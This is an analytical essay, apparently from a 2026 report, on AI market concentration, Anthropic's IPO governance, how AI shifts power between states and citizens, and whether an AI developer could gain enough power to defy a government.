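The lead can change hands often among the same few companies. Customers then benefit from competition, but a start-up without billions of dollars' worth of chips remains shut out. Epoch can rank only models that outsiders can test, so a developer that kept its strongest model for internal use could be further ahead than the rankings suggest. A seven-week lead is short unless the leader can use it to speed up its own research and pull away.

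Epoch estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, estimates a gap of four to seven months for cyber abilities. An ability that one company sells under strict conditions in January may therefore be available for anyone to download by summer. This is good news for people who fear a monopoly, but it gives banks and hospitals only a few months to repair their systems before attackers can use the same ability without supervision.

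Two users with the same model are still unequal if one can run far more copies of it, as in the lawsuit where one side had ten thousand agents and the other had one. A university that downloads an open-weight model may be able to run only a few dozen copies.

Falling prices are another sign of competition. OpenAI has made "aggressive price cuts" this year, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and in October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a model for routine work such as processing invoices, at half the price of two other OpenAI models. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports a third-quarter operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, which means OpenAI spent about two dollars for every dollar it earned. Investors are in effect paying part of users' bills, and prices could rise if investors stopped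 or if enough competitors dropped out of the market.

### Revenue and users

Anthropic and OpenAI are the two largest developers that do little besides AI, so their revenue is easier to compare than that of Google or Meta, whose AI sales are mixed with advertising and ordinary cloud services.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July–September 2025 | $1.4 billion | roughly $3.5 billion |
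| Revenue, July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, July–September 2026 | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Where the 2026 figures come from | a filing with the US securities regulator | unnamed people who know what OpenAI told investors |

Anthropic's filing is the better source because a company faces legal penalties for misleading investors in such a document. However, its quarterly figures are probably unaudited, unlike the $4.59 billion that Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives for all of 2025. The filing also reports a net loss of about $104 billion over nine months, but most of that reflects a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares, not money Anthropic spent. The two companies have calculated revenue differently, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

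Companies often prefer to quote a run rate, which is revenue from a recent period scaled up to a year. Based on third-quarter revenue, Anthropic's run rate is about $68 billion and OpenAI's is $40 billion. In September, however, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. To reach that level on actual sales, OpenAI would have had to earn almost $6 billion in September, after about $2 billion in each of the two previous months. The higher figure probably included something other than money already earned, such as signed contracts.

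OpenAI earned more than twice as much as Anthropic in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later it earned much less than Anthropic. Neither company's position looks secure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, notes that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47 per cent from the second quarter to the third, after growing by more than 140 per cent the quarter before, while OpenAI's growth sped up.

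OpenAI has more individual users than Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses. OpenAI told investors that ChatGPT has about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5 per cent of its weekly users, which implies nearly 1.2 billion users a week. More than half of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Those companies may also buy from OpenAI, so the figure doesn't show how much they depend on Anthropic.

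There are signs of growing dependence, though. Financial Express reports that existing customers now spend about nine times as much with Anthropic as they did a year ago. Over half of Anthropic's larger customers use both its programming platform and at least one of its applications, up from about 30 per cent at the end of 2025. A company can replace a single chatbot in an afternoon, but rebuilding hundreds of processes designed around one supplier's agents would take much longer.

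### Seven founders and five trustees

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company raised $81.3 billion, more than any company before it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. It was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027 and is raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

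The buyers got very little say in how Anthropic is run. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and no right to any profit. The share belongs to a company whose initial members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, including Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. They decide by majority how to vote the share, so any four of them can control its votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out.

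The founders also have votes through their ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that these shares give each founder 1.6 per cent of all votes, which brings the seven to about 61 per cent if they vote together. They own much less of the company, since each holds about 3.2 per cent of the main class of shares.

The founders do not choose most of the board, however. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the directors. The founders' majority decides the remaining board seats and most other questions that go to a shareholder vote. So neither Dario Amodei nor the founders as a group control Anthropic alone. The founders and trustees, twelve people in all, hold the decisive votes in a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

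Anthropic defends the arrangement by saying the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It could help if the company came under market pressure to release a dangerous model, because shareholders who wanted quick profits could not outvote the founders. It would equally protect the founders if they were the ones making the mistake. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the arrangement with SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Elon Musk alone.

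If fewer than three founders remain members for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share disappears, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. With exactly three members left, the share would survive, and two of them could direct it under majority rule.

Founder control is common among the other developers. Mark Zuckerberg has long held most of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held most of the votes at Alphabet. They hold these majorities through shares that carry ten votes each.

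### A developer's revenue and a country's taxes

Chile has about 20 million people and an economy of roughly $330 billion a year. It collects about a fifth of that in taxes, or $65 billion to $70 billion. Anthropic's run rate is about the same, at $68 billion, but this overstates the company's size because it is the best quarter so far multiplied by four. Over the twelve months to September, Anthropic took in about $35 billion, or half of Chile's taxes.

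Even so, the comparison shows how quickly a private company can gain the purchasing power of a state. Anthropic, with about 5,300 employees, increased its run rate twelvefold in a year, from under $6 billion. No country's tax revenue grows that fast. Anthropic can outbid Chile for engineers and chips, and it raised more on the day it listed than Chile collects in a year.

But neither Anthropic nor Chile can spend its money freely. Chile owes most of its revenue to pensioners, schools and hospitals, while Anthropic spends slightly more than it earns, mostly on compute. More importantly, Chileans pay taxes because the law requires it, while Anthropic's customers pay because they want the product and can leave for a competitor next month. Tax revenue is therefore partly a measure of hard power, unlike a company's sales.

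The US government is a better comparison than Chile, because if Anthropic ever refused a lawful order, it would probably be refusing that government. The US government, which also taxes Anthropic, collects more than $5 trillion a year, over seventy times the company's revenue run rate.

### What Barr warned about

The most prominent recent warning about concentration came from Federal Reserve Governor Barr, at Yale University on 12 November. "If a small number of AI firms dominate the market", he said, the wealth of their managers and owners "will surge", as quoted in The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*. He argued that AI favours large companies, because those with the most data and computing power can keep improving their models. Large businesses could then afford the best systems and take customers from smaller ones. The leaders' advantage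 "may prove to be unprecedented", he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*.

Barr was warning about a future danger. He said that "vigorous competition" had so far kept access to AI fairly broad, and that small businesses could do much of what they need with less advanced models. His figures on inequality also need careful interpretation. Workers' share of US national income was 52.8 per cent between April and June 2026, the lowest on record. But the decline began in 2001, long before AI chatbots were widely sold, and Barr attributes some of it to measurement problems. The share fell especially fast over the past year, which is consistent with his argument but does not prove it.

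He was also speaking about wealth and market power, and a company can have plenty of both without being able to defy anyone. That ability depends more on which layers are hard to replace. Chips and data centres are highly concentrated, and a competitor would need years to build either. Voting control is even more concentrated, at least at Anthropic and the other companies where founders hold a majority. Several developers could take the lead in models, and Anthropic and OpenAI are competing for revenue. Users can still switch, although businesses are finding it harder.

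Developers compete for the lead in AI models, but they all depend on chips and data centres, which a few companies control. A developer may have the best model in the world for seven weeks and still need chips from Nvidia and data centres owned by Amazon or Google. This limits what any one developer can do alone, and it means the US government has only a few companies to contact if it wants to stop a developer. Chile's government doesn't have that option, because almost none of those companies has to answer to it.

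## Does AI strengthen individuals against the state, or the state over individuals?

Almost anyone can use an AI model without owning the data centre it runs in, and the tax office and the police can use AI too. AI could therefore make people harder to govern or make governments harder to resist. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) argues that either change could end a free society.

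### The narrow corridor

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson think liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state that is too weak and one that is too strong. They call the state Leviathan, after Thomas Hobbes's 1651 book. An absent Leviathan cannot keep order or protect rights, so people are at the mercy of whoever is strongest nearby. A despotic Leviathan keeps order but represses anyone who objects. In the corridor, the state is strong enough to enforce the law and citizens are organised enough to make the state obey it.

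The balance of power between a state and its citizens does not maintain itself. Officials try to extend their powers, while citizens resist but also demand services that only a capable state can provide. New technology can upset this balance. Factories, for example, brought workers together in large numbers, which made mass protest easier to organise and harder to suppress. Democracies adapted in the early twentieth century by introducing social insurance and formal wage bargaining.

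Bullock and colleagues expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to upset the balance again. They define AGI as a system that performs at least as well as 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. It would strengthen both sides, so the outcome depends largely on who adopts it faster. If government agencies adopt it faster, they could watch and direct people more closely than any state before them. If private groups do, the government could lose the ability to enforce its rules, and people could stop seeing it as legitimate.

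This argument is about a future technology, and there are no data to test it. The corridor also allows for a better outcome, because in Acemoglu and Robinson's account free societies last when state and society grow stronger together. AI that helps both sides would be dangerous only if one gained an advantage the other could not match in time.

### What individuals could gain

AI most obviously strengthens individuals by giving them cheap expertise. Suppose a welfare office sends a woman a letter saying it has stopped her disability payments. She has to find out which rule the office applied, whether it applied the rule correctly and how to appeal before the deadline. Many people in her position would give up. An AI agent could compare the letter with the regulations, request her file and draft the appeal the same evening.

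If a million people did this, the office would receive more appeals than its staff could read. It might respond by making better decisions, or by letting its own software reject the agents' appeals. Bullock and colleagues also imagine agents that represent each citizen's views to the government between elections, or even vote on their behalf. They worry whether such a "digital twin" would be accurate, and whether people who delegated their politics would lose something by no longer taking part.

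AI could also let one person do the work of a whole firm. Bullock and colleagues expect organisations to emerge that coordinate hundreds or thousands of AI agents and may outcompete traditional hierarchies. Governments collect much of their tax through employers and sometimes learn of bosses' crimes from employees, so firms without employees would deprive them of both payroll tax and whistleblowers.

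Programming offers good evidence of how much one person gains from AI, since AI tools are especially advanced there. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, and compared their later activity. Tools that complete a line of code as the programmer types raised the number of saved changes by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work alone, to 180 per cent.

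But these programmers worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released only 30 per cent more finished versions of their software. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to weak links: AI writes code quickly, but people still have to review it, fit it together and decide when it is ready. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means one is a poor replacement for the other.

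A simplified, one-stage version of their model shows how tight this limit can be. Let A be the amount of code and H the human effort spent on turning it into a product. Set both to 1 before AI arrives and give them equal weight:

output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 comes from the elasticity, since 1 − 1/0.25 = −3. If AI makes code unlimited and free, the term with A shrinks to zero and output rises from 1 to about 1.26. That is only about 26 per cent more software, unless people also work more or AI takes over the later stages.

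Finding customers is another difficulty for one-person firms. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and more slowly in Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not grown in any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. Their data exclude software that companies build for themselves and measure quality only indirectly. Still, a one-person firm evidently needs customers as well as code, and often permits, a bank account and contracts that a court will enforce, all of which give a government ways to control it.

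### Harmful abilities in private hands

A state can tolerate citizens who write better appeals, but not thousands of people who could each start an epidemic. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether AI was making that danger more likely. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in summer 2025, they worked alone on tasks resembling those needed to make a virus. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet without AI. The others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

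Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could also have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without. With a success rate of only 6.6 per cent without AI, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

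Other measures were somewhat more favourable to AI. The tasks had 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the AI group. Hong and colleagues pooled the results after the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62. People with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, and both groups found YouTube more useful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

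The trial is reassuring about beginners who used the models of mid-2025. Developers have released much stronger models since then, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They also point out that trained scientists can notice a model's mistakes and ask it better questions, so AI may help experts more than it helps students. If a new model has a dangerous ability, open-weight models could bring that ability to the public within months, unless developers find a way to remove it before releasing them.

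### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, describes four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. AI moved them 8.2 points further than ordinary people did, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions.

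AI also persuaded people to give more to charity. In the last experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI model raised it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage came mainly from volume. It made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced it to write as slowly and briefly as a human, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people could hardly tell them apart. Such a tool could inform citizens or mislead them, depending on who instructs it.

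The effects mostly wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. Among those who replied, the shift in opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they found no lasting effect on donations. The participants had agreed to join a study and typically talked for 14 minutes, which few voters would do with a stranger's chatbot. A campaign or government that wanted lasting influence would have to reach people repeatedly, so control of the apps and websites where people talk may matter more than the most persuasive model.

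### What a state could gain

Watching a population used to require an enormous staff. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees for some 16 million inhabitants, and they could still read only a fraction of what people wrote. A government with enough computing power could use AI to read every message it intercepts.

Bullock and colleagues describe this change using the political scientist James C. Scott's idea of legibility. A government can regulate only what it can measure, so it keeps registers of births and requires companies to report their finances. AI could make much more of daily life legible by analysing camera footage, payments and messages as they come in. But people could also use AI to hide behind complicated company structures or invented identities, and billions of agents might generate more activity than any government office could track. Bullock and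 colleagues call this a "legibility arms race". It has already begun with money. Electronic payments helped suppress black markets in countries such as India, while cryptocurrencies gave money launderers new options.

The arms race may not affect everyone equally. Someone with a salary, a bank account and a phone is easy to monitor and has little reason to hide, while a professional fraudster has a strong reason to learn to avoid monitoring. A state could therefore tighten its control over ordinary people while losing track of criminals, leaving its citizens with both despotism and disorder.

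Cheaper monitoring also changes what laws do in practice. Legislators often write strict rules because they expect the police to overlook harmless breaches. American drivers are supposed to stop completely at a stop sign, but many roll slowly through an empty junction. Tesla's driving software copied this habit, which led to a recall by the US road safety regulator in 2022. Bullock and colleagues fear "perfect enforcement", in which AI-equipped cameras would hold human drivers to a complete stop too. They think this could have one benefit, because legislators would have to repair laws that are tolerable only because nobody applies them strictly. A government that recorded every breach but punished only some would be more dangerous, because it would always have a lawful charge to bring against a critic.

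Software could also replace the officials who apply the law. A caseworker who finds a rule absurd can delay applying it, look for an exception or talk to a journalist. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to make possible "artificial bureaucrats" that handle complicated cases as well as a person, but faster and more cheaply. Whoever controlled the system could change thousands of decisions at once, and Bullock and colleagues think this centralisation may be the most serious problem. Nobody can punish a program, and if many agencies use the same model, they may all repeat its mistakes. If the state no longer needed its citizens' work, it would have even less reason to correct those mistakes.

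Better software can also make government fairer. The US tax authority uses a simple automated program to start audits of people who claim a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are easy to process. This is partly why Black single mothers face a disproportionate number of audits. A more capable system could consider people's circumstances and examine the complicated returns of the rich, which would make the state stronger but hardly more despotic.

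Weaknesses within government can also limit what it gains from AI. Bullock and colleagues cite a field study in which a model identified fraudulent firms and inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist. The tax department still acted late and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for following up such cases.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Chinese police have adopted AI much more quickly. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest with government purchases of facial recognition software. The data cover 9,267 episodes of unrest from 2014 to 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog. In the three months after unrest, local police bought more facial recognition software and high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the software, they were hiring fewer officers, and a larger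 share of the new recruits worked at desks.

These purchases show that the police expected the software to work. It is harder to check whether it worked, because the police bought most of it in places where they expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues partly solved this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside the government's control. They predicted how much unrest each area would have from combinations such as thunder there and protests elsewhere in China on the same day. Then they checked whether protest-friendly weather had less effect in areas where the police already had more AI.

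The weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller where the stock of police AI was one standard deviation (a substantial difference between areas) higher. The effect was about half as large where the police had both more AI and more cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI that other parts of local government had bought. This suggests that the reduction came from policing with AI rather than from better local government in general.

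The figure of a quarter is uncertain. In the simplest calculation it passes only a loose test of statistical significance, at the 10 per cent level, although it passes the usual 5 per cent test once Beraja and colleagues adjust for population. Police purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, so areas with more AI may differ in ways that nobody measured. The data also don't show whether people stayed at home because they were afraid or because the police had already stopped the organisers. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

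They also found that repression helped the AI industry. Two years after winning their first police contract in an area with above-average unrest, companies had produced about 49 per cent more software, some of it for commercial customers. The companies also became three times as likely to start exporting, so local governments that wanted to prevent protests were helping to develop products that foreign police could buy.

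Facial recognition can show who was in a square, and language models can analyse what people say to one another. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026) notes that widely available models can do several things that state surveillance systems already do, including sorting texts by subject, mapping social networks, and picking out the names of people and places. It cites earlier research on Russia's Oculus project, which detects forbidden material online and monitors people who share it. This evidence shows that governments use such tools but, unlike the Chinese study, does not measure how much they reduce dissent.

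### The same tool in unequal hands

If citizens and officials had the same model, citizens might gain more from it than officials would. A ministry already has lawyers, statisticians and press officers, so AI adds less to its expertise than it does for someone who could never afford a lawyer. Some of the evidence supports this. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active programmers. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, a campaign would have gained 4.6 points per conversation by replacing elite debaters with AI, and 8.2 by replacing ordinary volunteers.

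But expertise is only one part of power. The table gives some examples of what remains unequal when both sides use the same model.

| Conflict | What AI offers both sides | What the citizen still needs | What the state already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal against an official decision | Legal research and drafting | The file and a timely answer | The file and the power to decide first |
| Tax inspection | Analysis of accounts | Evidence held by others | Records from banks and employers |
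| Protest | Planning and publicity | Protection from arrest | Police, cameras and prisons |
| Election campaign | Persuasive conversations | A way to reach voters | Official channels and, in some countries, the media |

Courts largely determine whether citizens can overcome these disadvantages. An independent judge can order the ministry to release the file, reverse its decision or free the protester, so a citizen with the better argument can win against a more powerful opponent. Where judges take instructions from the government, making the same argument achieves nothing and may get the citizen labelled a troublemaker. AI would therefore help citizens most in countries where the law already protects them, and help the police most in countries without that protection. The results from China fit the prediction about police, but they cannot show what would happen in a country with independent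 courts.

The state also has an advantage over individuals in access to data. An agent can find every error in its user's tax return, but it cannot show that the tax office treats her neighbours more leniently unless it can see their returns. Bullock and colleagues recommend privacy technology that would let an office check one fact without seeing the rest of a record. For example, a welfare office could confirm that an applicant's income was below the limit without learning where she worked or what she bought. But the government would have to agree to learn less than it could, and citizens can insist on this more easily before it has built a complete database.

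Empowering individuals can also strengthen the state. If somebody used AI to kill thousands of people, many voters who now dislike surveillance would probably demand it, and the police could argue that they had to monitor everyone's private computers to prevent another attack. This is another reason why strict limits on a few dangerous abilities might preserve more freedom than they took away. Bullock and colleagues accept that public safety may require restrictions on some powerful AI tools, and compare these restrictions to controls on access to advanced biotechnology. They would still have to persuade citizens that the government would not gradually extend the restrictions to tools that merely embarrassed it.

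Even with equal access, both sides would depend on the companies that supply the models. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those companies could influence the result of a political contest by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

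## Could an AI developer gain enough power to defy a state?

A developer that supplies models to citizens and officials has some influence over both. To become a rival power centre, it would have to turn that commercial position into the ability to refuse a lawful order without consequences. It could make the government dependent on its products, keep the best models for itself, replace its staff with AI, spend money on politics, or use a research lead to get further ahead of everyone else. All of these would bring influence long before they made defiance possible, and some may never make it possible.

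### A supplier the government cannot replace

A government ministry usually becomes dependent on an AI developer by buying a service because it works better than anything the ministry's own staff could build. The ministry then stops training people to do the work themselves, and after a few years it cannot easily go back. Governments would also struggle to build their own models. Segal notes that the US government invested about $3.3 billion in non-defence AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in American AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

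A government can depend on technology companies even if it buys nothing from them. Bradford (2026), in *How technology is reshaping the world order*, argues that governments hesitate to restrain these companies because they need them for economic growth and national security. Singh and Reuel report that the technology industry produced 17.7 per cent of Singapore's output in 2024, and they think companies could deter strict rules there merely by threatening to leave.

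A government can punish a supplier it depends on. The Pentagon punished Anthropic during a dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons while the US military was using Anthropic's model Claude in its operations in Iran.

### Keeping the best model

A developer could sell its second-best model and keep the best one for its own research, investments or cyber operations. The US government has shown that it can interfere with such an advantage. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for every foreign national. The order applied even to those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the department that users could get around the models' safeguards.

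Anthropic defended its safeguards but obeyed the US order. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. About 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure got Mythos back first. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing these and future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners after talks with the government, although Altman said he did not like officials picking the customers.

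The order required little preparation. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. So one department could take a leading developer's best products off the market with a letter, and for a few days the government decided who had exclusive use of Mythos.

Anthropic lost less than three weeks of sales of two models by obeying, so its compliance doesn't show what it would do if an order threatened its survival. The letter also arrived shortly after the company had released the models. Officials could not have restricted a model they had never heard of, so a developer that wanted to defy a state would benefit more from using a model secretly in-house than from selling an exclusive product.

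### Replacing staff

A company, like Weber's rulers, depends on staff who obey. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what happens if AI speeds up research, argues that loyal AI systems could end this dependence. It suggests that a company at the technological frontier might even build an automated army from scratch.

The paper's robot example explains how this could happen quickly. A good humanoid robot costs about $100,000. If it worked nearly all day and night at a manual job that pays $50,000 a year, it could replace about five people and earn its owner $250,000 a year. Even after running costs, it would pay for itself in less than six months, so the owner could double the number of robots about twice a year without borrowing.

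This calculation assumes that robots can do the jobs and that somebody will pay for the extra work. A company would also need factories, land and materials, and officials would probably notice if it began arming the robots.

Replacing office workers would attract less attention, and those workers still restrain developers. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political group that wants light regulation of AI. He dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees protested, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). If agents did most of OpenAI's work, far fewer employees could protest.

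### Elections and lobbying

Leading the Future was one of two large AI groups in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Its donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and it spent at least $54 million. Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules and spent more than $63 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) found that Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised.

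Of the 48 congressional candidates Leading the Future supported, 41 were elected, as were 10 of Public First's 17. These figures are a poor measure of influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. The two groups' contest over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, is more informative. He lost his congressional primary in June after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Gautam Mukunda, in a Bloomberg column carried by The Star as *AI is power-hungry in that other way, too*, thinks every American politician now knows what the industry will spend against a candidate it dislikes.

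Yet money did not reliably win elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that a group linked to Leading the Future put $4.8 million into Senator Darline Graham's campaign in South Carolina. She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, spent more than $445 million across the country, including $205 million on a failed Senate campaign in Texas, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good.

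Political spending also did not always buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, but he still publicly supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

Money may be more effective at stopping laws. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome determined opposition, so an industry that persuades 41 senators can block a law that most Americans want. Lobbying is also very cheap for the developers. Anthropic spent a company record of $2.11 million on federal lobbying from July to September, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and it earned that much revenue about every sixteen minutes.

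A company that can stop Congress from passing a law doesn't need to defy that law. This is influence rather than rivalry, but the difference may not matter to people the law would have protected. Influence in Congress also gives limited protection against the rest of the government. Anthropic nearly tripled its lobbying spending in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), and still received the Commerce Department's letter in June.

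### A research lead that compounds

The most ambitious route to defiance is to become so much better than everyone else that the government's levers stop working. Suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every four months for all developers. A developer with a four-month lead is one doubling ahead, so its models score twice as high as its nearest competitor's. A twelve-month lead is three doublings, or a factor of eight. The general formula is:

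gap = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If the lead and the doubling time stay the same, so does the ratio between the leader's capability and its rival's. Epoch AI found a median lead of about seven weeks among real developers, which would make the leader only about 1.3 times as capable.

| Lead | Gap if capability doubles every four months | Gap if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months | 8 | 4,096 |
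| Four months | 2 | 16 |
| One month | 1.2 | 2 |

If AI systems take over AI research and make everyone's progress four times as fast, a four-month lead would mean a 16-fold gap instead of a twofold one. Competitors can shorten the lead by hiring the leader's engineers, training their models on the answers of the leader's models, or stealing the weights. If this cut the lead from four months to one, the gap would fall back to twofold, even with the faster research. The gap therefore widens only if research speeds up more than copying does.

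The gap grows further if only the leader's research speeds up. Suppose the leader starts twice as capable as its competitor and doubles its capability every two months, while the competitor still takes four months to double. After a year, the leader has doubled six times and the competitor three times, so the leader is 16 times as capable.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* shows that a lead can grow even when nobody gets a special advantage. Its example concerns whole economies. It assumes that growth itself keeps accelerating, so that the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), where e is about 2.72. If one group is one unit of time ahead on the same curve, the ratio between the two is:

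e^((t+1)²) ÷ e^(t²) = e^(2t+1)

At t = 1 the leader's economy is about 20 times as large as the follower's, and at t = 2 about 150 times. The gap widens only because the leader reaches the steeper part of the curve earlier. With ordinary exponential growth, the leader's economy would stay about 2.7 times as large.

The paper calls this a toy example, and the example leaves out the most important obstacles. In it, followers never copy the leader, and a shortage of chips, electricity or experiments never limits growth. If the leader hit such a limit first, the followers could catch up.

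Even a large and lasting gap in capability would not produce an equally large gap in power. A model that can complete tasks eight times as long might do two days of human work instead of two hours, but that would not give its developer eight times as much money or eight times as many weapons. The programmers on GitHub, for instance, wrote far more code with AI agents but released only somewhat more software. The value of a better model also depends on the contest. In a cyberattack, a slightly better model might find the one weakness that the defender missed. But even a much better model is no help if police have already switched off the computers it runs on.

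The leader would therefore need to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that it could buy up minerals, chips and sites for power stations, or file patents on an enormous scale. These steps would work well against competitors but poorly against a government, since patents and property rights depend on courts to enforce them. The paper also mentions solar farms on the high seas or in space, where no court has full control but no police force would protect them.

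### Bremmer's technopolar world and Walt's reply

In 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared, the political analyst Ian Bremmer argued that the world was becoming "technopolar", meaning shaped by large technology companies as well as states. Axios' *Treating tech giants as nation-states* (2021) quotes his claim that these companies exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, where regulators have little power.

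Bremmer's main example in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Facebook and Twitter banned President Trump, payment companies cut him off, and Amazon, Apple and Google removed Parler, a social network that rioters had used. He points out that the companies chose to do this themselves, while Congress and the courts could do little.

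Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, replied that states would win. In an extract published in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021), he argues that companies depend on laws that governments make and enforce, including those that let companies exist. People turn to their government in an emergency rather than to the head of Apple. Governments also decide when to fight, and citizens in nearly every country are willing to go to war for them. He adds that the Chinese company Huawei suddenly could not get the chips it needed because a government had blocked the sales.

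Walt is more convincing on who has the final say. When the platforms banned Trump, no law or court had told them to keep him, so they were not defying a state. Bremmer concedes that their servers, money and employees are in places that states control. But the United States, not Huawei's own government, cut off the company's chips, and a small country could not have done the same. Walt's argument is therefore strongest for the few countries that control important supplies. His argument about war also assumes human soldiers, so it would be weaker if machines did the fighting.

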